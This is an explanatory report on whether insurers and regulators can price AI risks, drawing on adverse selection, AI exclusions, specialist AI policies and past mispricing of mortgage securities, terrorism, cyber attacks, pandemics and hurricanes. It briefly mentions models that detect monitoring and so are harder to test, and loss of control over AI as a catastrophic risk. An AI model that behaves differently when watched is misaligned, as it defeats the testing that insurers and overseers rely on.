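Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy insurance and the insurer can't tell which they are. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful firms, with a 0.5% chance of a $10 million loss, and half are careless firms, with a 1.5% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each firm at least $100,000 to break even. This is a bargain for a careless firm, whose expected loss is $150,000, but it is twice a careful firm's expected loss of $50,000. If all the careful firms left, the insurer would lose an average of $50,000 on each remaining policy and have to raise its price to $150,000. Some careful firms would stay because they value protection from a bad year, but the insurer's customers would still be riskier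 than it had planned for.

The Geneva Association surveyed 600 businesses in six countries and found that those that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance. This is consistent with adverse selection, but companies can become more careful after a failure, so these firms are not necessarily the worst risks.

Insurers know even less about frontier models that developers keep from the public. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not judge the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model because access to it was restricted. They had to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

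Insurers also have few past claims to learn from. EconoFact cites the lack of reliable incident data as one reason insurers have doubts about covering large AI losses. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and reported that most answers reflected opinions instead of data, because insurers collected little information about how their customers used AI.

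The claims data that insurers do have can quickly become outdated. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. A customer that kept upgrading could have agents handling tasks eight times as long by the end of a 12-month policy. Attackers are also getting faster. According to Gallagher Re, they typically took more than two years to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure in 2018, but only about ten hours in 2026.

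Some insurers avoid this problem by covering a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This makes the price more reliable, but a customer that upgrades its model could lose its cover. Other policies exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. Users of frontier models may struggle to meet that condition, since Anthropic admits that developers can't fully control what their models do.

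### Exclusions and silent cover in 2026

Most insurance cover for AI losses today is accidental. Many general business policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so an insurer may have to pay for an AI loss that it never considered when setting the premium. Aon estimates that this "silent cover", as insurers call it, accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk they bear, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Silent cover can compensate victims, but it gives the customer no financial reason to use AI carefully until the insurer starts to charge for the risk.

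Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk. According to the National Law Review, form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so the policy still covers bodily injury and property damage. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to coverage for products and completed work.

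By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review of state filings cited by Bloomberg Law. This total can include the same exclusion filed in many states, and it does not measure how many customers have lost cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers were involved and that state regulators approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI.

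Filing an exclusion gives an insurer permission to use it, but the insurer may never do so. American International Group, one of the largest insurers to file, said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions as limited so far. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a guide for policyholders from the law firm Jones Day, explains that traditional policies still cover many AI losses. For example, a business whose hiring software discriminates may be able to claim on its employment policy.

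Some AI exclusions would leave large gaps in coverage if insurers used them widely. W. R. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could include claims against a company that used software with an AI feature. The Insurance Services Office is also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to buy elsewhere.

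As evidence that insurers are retreating, CSIS presents a grid of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of policy, with 90 of the 112 combinations marked as excluded. But a grid like this would look alarming for almost any set of risks, because each kind of policy is designed for only some of them. A business needs only one policy that covers each risk, and does not expect employment insurance to cover patent disputes or cyber insurance to cover defective products.

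### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The table gives the limits that CSIS and Hindustan Times report.

| Seller | What it covers | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by a customer's AI model | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | AI risks, for customers including the voice-AI company ElevenLabs | $50 million |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, invented answers and breaches of regulations | $25 million |

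Testudo, another specialist, launched cover in January 2026 for companies that face lawsuits over their use of generative AI. The largest reported cover for a frontier developer is OpenAI's, at about $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is about a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* attributes the OpenAI figure to unnamed sources quoted by the Financial Times.

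Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure itself. A captive can set aside money for ordinary claims. But unless it buys cover from other insurers, it brings in no outside capital, so the company still cannot pay for losses larger than its own assets.

A small policy also gives a developer little financial reason to prevent a large disaster. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of using up its $50 million limit, the insurer's expected loss is $500,000 a year, whether the disaster would cost $60 million or $1 trillion. Halving that chance might save the developer $250,000 a year in premiums, far less than the $3 billion cost of the safety measure considered earlier.

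### The case that cover will grow

Insurers may need more time. Cyber insurance also began with exclusions and small policies, then grew into a large market over about two decades. Semafor notes that cyber insurers suffered heavy early losses, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and improved their models of the risk. Insurers could do the same with AI. Demand seems strong: more than 90% of the businesses in the Geneva Association's survey wanted AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that included it. The Geneva Association warns, however, that this willingness to pay is surprisingly high.

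Most AI losses are small enough to insure. Bloomberg Law argues that AI incidents can be severe without being catastrophic, such as when an agent makes unauthorised payments or a robot injures workers. Insurers already cover similar losses, and many of these incidents would affect only one customer.

Existing policies also reward testing. Munich Re bases its price on the error rate of the customer's model, so a company can pay less by reducing errors. It pays out if the model's performance falls below an agreed level, even if nobody sues. Beazley, a London insurer, asks customers how they manage AI before covering them.

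Testing could partly make up for the lack of past claims, because an insurer can run a model thousands of times without waiting for accidents. But tests are less likely to reveal rare failures than common ones, and models that can detect monitoring are harder to assess.

Insurers can also influence safety by refusing to cover a company that does not meet their conditions. CSIS points out that business customers often won't work with a supplier that has no insurance. A developer might therefore accept an insurer's safety tests to keep its customers, even if the policy is small.

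Trout and colleagues predict that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on incident data, safety standards and testing. They do not think AI insurance can develop as cyber insurance did, by starting small and expanding as claims accumulate, because AI changes too fast for past claims to be a good guide to future ones.

### Who is making these claims

Several of the most confident statements about AI insurance come from people who sell it. Trout and three of his co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. One of those co-authors, company co-founder Rune Kvist, told The Wall Street Journal that the planned AI listings were drawing attention to gaps in insurance. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said that cover worth billions for the biggest AI companies "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Specialist insurers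 also estimate that the largest AI companies' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

Such sellers benefit if customers believe the danger is large and specialists can insure part of it. Brokers such as Marsh and Aon also have a reason to oppose exclusions and encourage new policies, because they earn money by arranging insurance. Kalinich, whose views feature heavily in the CSIS paper, is also one of Trout's co-authors, so the two works are not independent evidence.

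Current policy limits are stronger evidence than these forecasts, because insurers have little reason to understate how much cover they offer. The limits show how much insurers will risk today, though not how much they might risk in 2030.

### What better data could fix

An incident database would help insurers estimate how often ordinary AI failures happen and what they cost. Independent audits could reduce adverse selection by letting an insurer charge the careful firm in the example $50,000 and the careless one $150,000, plus expenses and the cost of capital. Records of which model each customer uses would let insurers avoid covering too many customers who depend on the same provider. In the earlier table, spreading customers across three models reduced the premium by about 60%.

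CSIS argues that every other failure would be easier to fix if insurers knew more about their customers. That information could plausibly help with premiums and average losses, but it is much less likely to help with the maximum possible loss.

Insurers could not quickly learn the probability of a catastrophe from any database. Suppose five frontier developers operate for ten years without causing one. Even if each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be about an 8% chance that none occurred. Insurers therefore could not safely conclude that the annual risk per developer was below 5%, and they would know even less about the more capable models that came next.

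Even if the insurer knew the exact odds of the $1 trillion disaster, it would still lack the $990 billion in capital it needs to cover the loss. The $109 billion premium is already based on a known probability of exactly 1%, and uncertainty about that probability would push the price higher.

Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance will not cover the most extreme risks, including biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and the loss of control over AI. They think these require other arrangements, such as government backstops. They also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses shared by many policyholders that insurers cannot price, such as those from a failure at a company that supplies AI models.

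## How earlier extreme risks were mispriced

Insurers and investors have often sold protection against extreme risks for much less than they later wished they had charged. Mortgage securities, terrorism, cyber attacks, pandemics and hurricanes all produced losses that surprised the people who had agreed to bear them. These people had often left the risk out of the price altogether or missed a reason why many losses would happen at once, and few had estimated the risk carefully but got the figure wrong.

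These cases are famous because they went badly, so they make insurers look worse at pricing than they are. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic before 2020, and the insurers of American nuclear plants have made money for decades, but neither case gets much attention.

A large loss also does not prove that the earlier price was too low. An insurer that charges $12 million a year to cover a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss is charging more than its expected loss of $10 million, but it may still have to pay $1 billion next year. Better evidence comes from how sellers set the price and what the same risk cost in other markets.

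### Mortgage securities

In the years before 2008, banks bought up home loans, pooled them and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. Investors thought the best of these claims were about as safe as government bonds. *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) points out that American mortgage defaults had been low and house prices had risen almost continuously since the Second World War. Credit-rating agencies agreed, giving their top rating, AAA, to about 60% of such pooled securities worldwide, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

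A bank could make safe claims from risky loans by deciding who would lose money first. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains this with two bonds that each promise $1 and have a 10% chance of default. The bank pools them and sells two claims, called tranches, of $1 each. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing (10% × 10%). If the bonds always default together, it has a 10% chance of failing, the same as either bond.

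Between these extremes, the chance that both bonds default is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between defaults, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). At a correlation of only 0.1, the senior tranche's chance of failing is 1.9%, almost double what it would be if defaults were independent. The average loss on the pool stays at 10% whatever the correlation. An analyst could therefore get the average default rate right and still badly underestimate the risk of the senior tranche.

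Banks then repeated the process by pooling middle-ranking tranches from many securities and dividing the new pool into tranches. These pooled securities are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and a CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs is a CDO-squared. Securities whose collateral was itself structured in this way grew from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, assuming each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years and that defaults within a pool had a correlation of 0.2. In each pool, the middle tranche absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of the pool's value, and the senior tranche absorbed anything above that. They built a CDO-squared from the 40 middle tranches. The table shows the ratings, without plus and minus signs, under the original assumptions and after changing one assumption at a time. Ratings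 below BBB count as speculative.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

The middle tranche of the CDO-squared starts with the highest credit rating. If the chance of default is 10% instead of 5%, the tranche's expected payments fall by half. The tranches beneath it are thin, so a moderate rise in defaults wipes out many of them at once.

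Agencies had little history from which to estimate these figures, because large-scale lending to subprime borrowers (those with poor credit records) was new. Many pools also contained loans made in the same places and at the same time, which made simultaneous defaults more likely. The agencies also had a financial interest in the business. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured securities.

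Before the financial crisis, insuring the safest securities made from commercial property loans cost 0.02% a year, or $20,000 for $100 million of cover, according to *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations* (Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang, 2012). During the crisis, the same cover cost 7%, or $7 million.

The losses were concentrated in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) made from other structured securities. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2011) identifies 727 of these, with an original value of $641 billion, and estimates that investors would have to write off $420 billion, or 65%. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) reports that ordinary AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013, and concludes that the rating agencies had misrated them only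 modestly.

These findings fit the simulation, in which the first-round senior tranche survives errors that ruin the CDO-squared. They also explain why CDOs lost more than all the mortgage securities issued without government backing, whose losses came to less than $350 billion, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. CDO losses could be larger because banks used credit default swaps, contracts that insure a bond against default, to expose many CDOs to the same mortgage bonds.

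### AIG's losses

The insurer AIG sold credit default swaps on about $78 billion of the safest tranches of such CDOs. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit that sold them, told investors that he could not see a realistic scenario in which AIG would lose a dollar on the swaps. Regulators did not treat the swaps as insurance, so AIG did not have to hold reserves against them as it would when insuring a house or a ship.

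AIG had promised to hand over cash as the CDOs fell in price or if agencies cut its own credit rating. By September 2008 it could not meet these demands, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. The government eventually committed up to $182 billion. Nearly $30 billion of the $99 billion that AIG lost that year came from the swaps, and more came from mortgage bonds that another part of the business had bought.

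The government later recovered its money and made a profit of about $23 billion. Part of that profit came from AIG shares and from CDOs that the Federal Reserve had financed at about half their face value, so it doesn't prove that AIG had charged enough for its protection. It does show that prices can overstate eventual losses during a panic as well as understate them beforehand. Banks that had bought AIG's protection also discovered that it depended on a taxpayer rescue, which nobody had accounted for in the fee.

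Sales of structured securities fell from about $100 billion a quarter at their peak to less than $5 billion in early 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required many issuers to keep at least 5% of the credit risk they created, and moved standardised swaps to clearing houses that collect collateral every day. Both rules make sellers put up money before a disaster, when the cost can still influence what they do.

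### Whether investors charged enough for economic collapse

Even a correct probability of default is not enough to set a bond's price. Suppose two bonds each have a 1% chance of failing. The first fails at random, and the second fails only in a depression, when an extra dollar is worth three times as much to an investor. The second should pay roughly three times as much extra interest to cover the same expected loss. A credit rating does not distinguish between them, because it measures the chance or size of a loss but not the state of the economy when the loss occurs.

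*Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval et al., 2007) tested whether investors in senior tranches, which lose money only when many companies fail together, were paid enough for that risk. It examined tranches linked to an index of large American companies' debt, and used stock-market options to estimate what investors charged elsewhere for protection against a deep economic slump. A buyer of an AAA tranche could have earned four to five times as much extra interest by taking a comparable risk in the options market. The gap remained when the analysis excluded stock-market falls of more than 60% over five years, so it did not depend on an event worse than any in American history.

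The 2009 paper "Economic Catastrophe Bonds" concluded that investors had compared senior tranches of collateralized debt obligations with corporate bonds of the same rating, which carry a very different risk. Banks could exploit this by creating securities whose losses were concentrated in the worst years for the economy.

Collin-Dufresne and colleagues dispute the result. Coval and his co-authors had matched their model only to the price of insuring the index for five years. Prices for shorter periods show that investors also expected some companies to fail suddenly for reasons of their own. An economy-wide collapse therefore accounts for less of the total risk, so senior tranches should be cheaper to insure. After including the shorter-term prices, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues find little sign of mispricing before the crisis. They can explain the prices during the crisis only by adding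 a small chance of a catastrophic market crash.

They also doubt that the banks and hedge funds that dominated this market would have made such a basic mistake. Their objection is strong for corporate debt, but neither study tests mortgage securities, which had much shorter records and many buyers who were less specialised. Traders may therefore have priced the risk of collapse reasonably well for familiar companies and badly for a new kind of loan.

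### Neglected risks

Gennaioli and colleagues offer a theory of how everyone in a market can overlook a danger without any deception. In their model, investors insist on safe assets and banks create them, but both fail to consider an unlikely outcome.

Suppose a project will pay $150 if the economy grows, $80 in a downturn and $50 in a severe recession. If everyone considers all three outcomes, a bank can sell investors only $50 of claims that are certain to be paid. If nobody thinks about the severe recession, it can sell $80 of claims that seem safe. When news reminds investors of the recession, they realise that those claims may pay only $50, and they rush to sell. Banks cannot afford to buy all the claims back, so the price collapses even if no one has borrowed to invest.

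In this theory, neglecting a risk causes securities to be mispriced and leads banks to create too many of them, because a risk that no one considers doesn't limit how many they can sell. Minor news can then set off a crisis, since investors react to being reminded of the risk as well as to any change in its odds.

According to Gennaioli and colleagues, investors were surprised by how fast house prices fell and how badly this damaged AAA-rated CDOs, though the paper does not claim they had thought prices could never fall. The same pattern had appeared in the early 1990s, when falling interest rates led homeowners to prepay their mortgages on an unprecedented scale, ruining securities designed to withstand prepayment. It appeared again in 2008, when one money-market fund could no longer repay investors a full dollar per share and customers withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from the industry.

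The theory is hard to separate from an explanation based on incentives. A rating agency that earns fees from high ratings has a reason not to look for risks, and its neglect would look like an honest oversight. The difference affects the remedy, because better information can correct an oversight, but an agency with a reason to ignore the danger may ignore the information too.

### Terrorism insurance

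Trout recounts that before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in their standard commercial policies at no extra charge. They continued to do so despite attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and after IRA bombings in the City of London, British insurers had withdrawn cover until the government agreed to support it.

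The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion of damage. Insurers paid $32.5 billion of that, making the attacks the costliest event in their history at the time. They had charged nothing for terrorism risk, which was a clearer mistake than most because no plausible probability of a major attack justifies a price of zero. If insurers had expected one such loss every 200 years, the industry would have needed about $160 million a year to break even.

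After the attacks of September 11th 2001, insurers went from charging too little for terrorism cover to charging too much. Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it only $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year, raising the price per dollar of cover more than 275-fold. Insurers would have broken even at the old price if the airport suffered a total loss once in 6,000 years, and at the new price if it suffered one every 22 years. The second figure is hardly more credible as a forecast than the first. Insurers had lost much of their capital and could charge heavily for the use of what remained.

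By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded in November with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created a federal backstop. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, who may decline it, and the government shares the cost of a very large attack. Congress most recently extended the programme in 2019, until the end of 2027, on these terms:

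- The Treasury must certify the attack as terrorism, and federal payments begin only if the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million.
- Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the relevant kinds of insurance the year before.
- The government pays 80% of losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
- Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above $100 billion in a year.

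An insurer with $5 billion of relevant premiums would therefore have a $1 billion deductible. If an attack cost it $3 billion, it would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, or $1.4 billion in total. The government would pay the other $1.6 billion.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection. It can recover its costs afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, and after smaller attacks it must collect 140% of the mandatory recoupment amount. The protection brought cover back, but it left the most extreme part of the risk without an upfront price. A company that owns a likely target pays nothing extra for the taxpayer backing its insurer receives.

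Insurers have had few chances to learn whether their new prices are right. In the programme's first 20 years, the Treasury did not certify any attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Specialists now sell models of terrorism risk, and Trout finds some evidence that prices vary by industry. But he says underwriters consider the models very uncertain and only better than nothing.

### NotPetya and cyber insurance

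In June 2017, attackers hid destructive software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. Insured losses came to about $3 billion.

The drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion for damage from a cyber attack under property policies that covered "all risks" unless the policy excluded them. Its insurers had not charged separately for the risk of such an attack. They refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey court ruled in 2021 that the exclusion referred to traditional military action, noting that insurers had kept the old wording although cyber attacks had become common. An appeal court agreed in 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers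 in January 2024, before the state's highest court could rule.

The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich over a claim of about $100 million, which they settled in 2022. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Insurers responded to a risk they had overlooked by charging for part of it and leaving their customers to bear the worst losses.

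Trout takes a favourable view of cyber pricing. Insurers judge a line of business by its loss ratio, the claims they pay as a share of the premiums they collect, and usually aim for 40–60%. American cyber insurers' loss ratio in 2017 was only 32.4%, despite NotPetya and another global attack, WannaCry. Even the hardest-hit specialists in the largest and most complicated policies rarely paid out more than about 130% of their premiums, and they usually recovered within two years.

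But cyber loss ratios miss much of NotPetya's cost because they do not include claims on property policies such as Merck's. The 2017 ratios are therefore better evidence that insurers can keep large losses out of cyber policies than that they can price them. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers also protect themselves with exclusions and low limits for catastrophes.

Claims on cyber insurance surged in 2020 and 2021, and by the end of 2021 American customers were paying more than twice as much as a year earlier. Trout attributes the surge to the pandemic, when employees worked on poorly protected home networks and fraudsters exploited public fear. Because loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) later returned to normal, he treats the mispricing as a failure to anticipate pandemics. That may be too generous to insurers, because ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and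 demand payment, was already spreading before 2020. Loss ratios also returned to normal partly because insurers raised prices and imposed stricter security conditions.

Cyber insurers have not yet faced the disaster they fear most. One estimate from 2023 puts the American insured loss from a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe at $30 billion, ten times the insured loss from NotPetya. If such an event actually happened once in 50 years on average, an insurer that charged for once in 250 would still have about an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one, and its accounts would look excellent. A few good years are therefore only weak evidence of whether a price is right, as is a single large loss.

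### Pandemics and business interruption

Business-interruption insurance replaces a company's income when it has to close, usually because of physical damage such as a fire. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, American insurers introduced a standard exclusion for losses caused by viruses. Many insurers elsewhere also thought they had excluded pandemics, so they did not charge for them. The usual reason for avoiding the risk, according to *Insuring the Uninsurable* (2022), is that a pandemic strikes customers everywhere at once and the whole industry lacks the capacity to pay them.

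When governments closed much of the economy in 2020, businesses claimed on their insurance. American courts mostly sided with insurers because the virus had not physically damaged the premises. In Britain, many policies had an extra clause covering disease near the premises or closure by the authorities. In January 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled largely in policyholders' favour in a test case that potentially affected 370,000 of them. Insurers that had promised to pay for a local outbreak therefore had to cover losses from a national one.

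Life insurers fared better. They had used records of past epidemics to estimate how many extra deaths a pandemic might cause, and European regulators required them to hold capital for one. Trout cites this as a success, and it was, but the insurers were also lucky that Covid-19 mainly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance. A virus as dangerous to young adults as the 1918 influenza would have been a harder test of the same prices.

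Trout concludes from his cases that insurers competently price risks they recognise, even when the odds are uncertain, but fail at risks they never consider. This distinction is easier to apply in hindsight. Insurers knew about terrorism in 2001, and in 2020 one department of an insurer could have a pandemic model while another did not know that a pandemic would cause it losses. Trout's conclusion also favours his employer's AI insurance business.

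### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017, the World Bank issued bonds to raise emergency money for poor countries during a pandemic. Investors would receive high interest, partly funded by donor governments, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The riskier of the two classes of bonds covered more diseases.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $225 million | $95 million |
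| Annual interest above the market rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Most that investors could lose to a coronavirus | 16.7% | 100% |
| Paid out for Covid-19 | $37.5 million | $95 million |

Similar contracts in the form of swaps paid another $63 million, bringing the total to about $196 million.

For a coronavirus, the bonds would pay only after at least 250 deaths in developing countries, at least 20 of them in a second country, with cases growing and 12 weeks passed since the start of the outbreak. The waiting period prevented any payment before late March 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world. The first calculation after that date found that cases in the eligible countries were not growing fast enough. The bonds met all the conditions in mid-April, about 11 weeks after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency and after more than 100,000 people had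 died worldwide. The money went to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020. The bonds required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and nearly all the deaths were in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

The main error in the World Bank's pandemic bonds was in the trigger, which defined a pandemic precisely enough for investors to price the risk but released the money too late to help contain one. The price was not obviously wrong. The extra interest came to about $25 million a year, or roughly $70 million by the time of the payout, and investors in the bonds lost $132.5 million. The World Bank did not issue a second set.

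### Hurricane insurance after Andrew

Until 1992, insurers commonly set hurricane premiums by averaging their claims over the previous few decades. This worked poorly in Florida, which had been through an unusually quiet period while developers filled its coast with expensive buildings. The average therefore included too few storms and too few houses. The most expensive hurricane for insurers before 1992 was Hugo in 1989, at about $4 billion.

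Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion. Eleven of them failed. Karen Clark, who had founded one of the first catastrophe-modelling firms five years earlier, estimated within hours that losses could exceed $13 billion, but many underwriters did not believe her.

Karen Clark's method of modeling catastrophes became standard after Hurricane Andrew. A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible hurricane seasons and estimates the damage each storm would do to insured buildings, based on the strength of the wind and each building's location and construction. Insurers use the results to estimate their losses in an average year and in the worst year out of 100. The models can also include buildings that did not exist when earlier storms struck, which an average of past claims leaves out.

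The models changed prices as well as forecasts. Insurers raised premiums and made homeowners pay a percentage of their home's insured value before hurricane coverage began. Florida strengthened its building rules and set up a state fund to share insurers' largest losses. Investors put billions of dollars into new Bermuda reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. Catastrophe bonds followed in the mid-1990s and came to be used by insurers, reinsurers and state funds (Chicago Fed, 2018).

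In 2005, Hurricane Katrina cost insurers about $41 billion, far more than Andrew had, but the industry as a whole could still pay. The models had largely missed the possibility that New Orleans' flood defences would fail, and modellers had to revise them again. Florida's insurance market also never became fully private. Its state-backed insurer had more than a million policies in 2023, partly because private companies had left or gone bankrupt. Still, insurers now charge noticeably more to cover a weak house on the coast than a strong one inland, which gives owners and builders a reason to reduce the risk.

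### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel to AI risk is the hidden correlation in mortgage lending. Lenders spread mortgages across thousands of borrowers, but the borrowers depended on the same housing market. Businesses in unrelated industries may likewise seem like independent risks while relying on the same AI model. As in the two-bond example, years of data on how often each business suffers an AI failure would not show how often they would all suffer one together.

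Lack of historical data is also a problem for AI, and probably a worse one. Rating agencies had little data on subprime borrowers, but they at least knew what a default was. Tran argues that finance and healthcare produce a fairly narrow set of recognisable risks, whereas a general-purpose technology can cause harm in many ways that change over time. An insurer might foresee that AI agents will cause accidents but not which kind of policy will have to pay, as happened with NotPetya and the pandemic.

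Investors can neglect a risk even after a public warning. Mortgage investors knew that house prices could fall, but they failed to work out what a rapid fall would do to their own securities. Anthropic warned investors about existential risk in its prospectus, but an investor can similarly accept that an AI catastrophe is possible and leave it out when calculating what a share is worth.

This comparison is limited because the buyers of CDOs lost their own money. That gave them a reason to demand a higher return once they noticed the danger, and they did, whereas a developer's investors would bear only a small part of the loss from an AI catastrophe.

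Hurricane insurance is the most hopeful precedent, but it depends on conditions that extreme AI risks may not meet. About 300 hurricanes have struck the mainland United States since 1851, so modellers can check their work against many storms. The physics of wind stays the same from year to year, and storms do not change course in response to sea walls. Most importantly, even Hurricane Andrew left most insurers in business and able to use what they had learned.

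Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face could help insurers price similar accidents, much as ordinary storms help them price other ordinary storms, but these incidents are a poor guide to the odds of a catastrophe. Insurers also could not correct their premiums after the first extreme loss if it destroyed them or the society they serve.

Terrorism may be a better guide than hurricanes to pricing AI disasters that society would survive. Terrorists adapt to defences, large attacks are rare, and insurers have no long record of comparable losses from which to estimate future ones. Insurers started charging for terrorism cover after 2001, but a quarter of a century later the commercial market still relies on a federal programme that Congress introduced as a temporary measure.

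## Why regulators struggle to put a number on rare disasters

A government can order a developer to take safety precautions at its own expense, without waiting for a lawsuit or an insurer. But American agencies usually have to compare a major rule's costs with its benefits, and like insurers, they don't know how likely AI disasters are.

### How agencies weigh a rule

In a cost-benefit analysis, an agency lists what could happen with and without a rule, estimates how likely each outcome is, and puts a monetary value on the lives and property at stake. It then discounts future costs and benefits (counts them for less than immediate ones) and compares the totals.

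Suppose an agency is deciding whether to require the $3 billion safety measure from the earlier example, which halves a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The measure reduces the expected loss by $5 billion, so the rule passes, even though the developer would not have paid for it voluntarily.

American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. If a rule reduces the risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of a million people, it prevents ten deaths on average, and agencies count that as a benefit of $100 million. They base the $10 million on what people accept in exchange for small changes in their own risk, such as higher wages for dangerous work.

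The discount rate matters most for distant disasters. A $1 trillion loss in 50 years counts as $372 billion today at a rate of 2% a year, $228 billion at 3%, and $34 billion at 7%.

Some rules don't have to pass a cost-benefit test. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health. Congress could treat AI the same way, but legislators would then have to decide themselves how much safety was worth paying for.

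### What the calculation lacks for AI

If the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 0.1% instead of 1%, halving it saves only $0.5 billion and the rule fails the cost-benefit test. The rule also fails if the chance is 1% but the rule reduces it by a tenth instead of half. An agency therefore needs to know how dangerous the technology is and how well the rule would work, but it doesn't have good evidence of either for advanced AI.

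The agency can instead calculate how effective the rule would have to be. The $3 billion measure is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points. This helps when experts broadly agree about the danger. But the two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and 20%. If estimates for the $1 trillion disaster varied as widely, the first group would reject the measure even if it removed the whole risk, while the second would accept it if it removed 1.5% of the risk.

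Like an insurer, an agency can learn little from a few years without a disaster. If the annual chance of disaster is 1%, a rule that halves it raises the chance of a disaster-free decade only from 90% to 95%, so a review after ten years would probably find no disaster whether or not the rule had worked. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) describes the same difficulty in deepwater drilling, where a new technology created a danger with little history.

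Some economists think that agencies should stop trying to estimate the probability of such disasters. John Kay and Mervyn King argue that people can discuss catastrophic pandemics, or "our subjection to robots", only through stories, and that giving odds is misleading. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, rejects this view. It uses the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had assigned probabilities even when they say they can't. Someone who crosses a road treats the chance of being hit as acceptably small, and an official who rejects a safety rule makes a similar judgement about the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

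An agency that rejects the $3 billion measure is acting as if the measure would cut the chance of disaster by less than 0.3 percentage points, but the official still doesn't know how much less. The true reduction might be 0.2 points or 0.00002, and the agency would need to know which before deciding on a measure that cost $1 billion.

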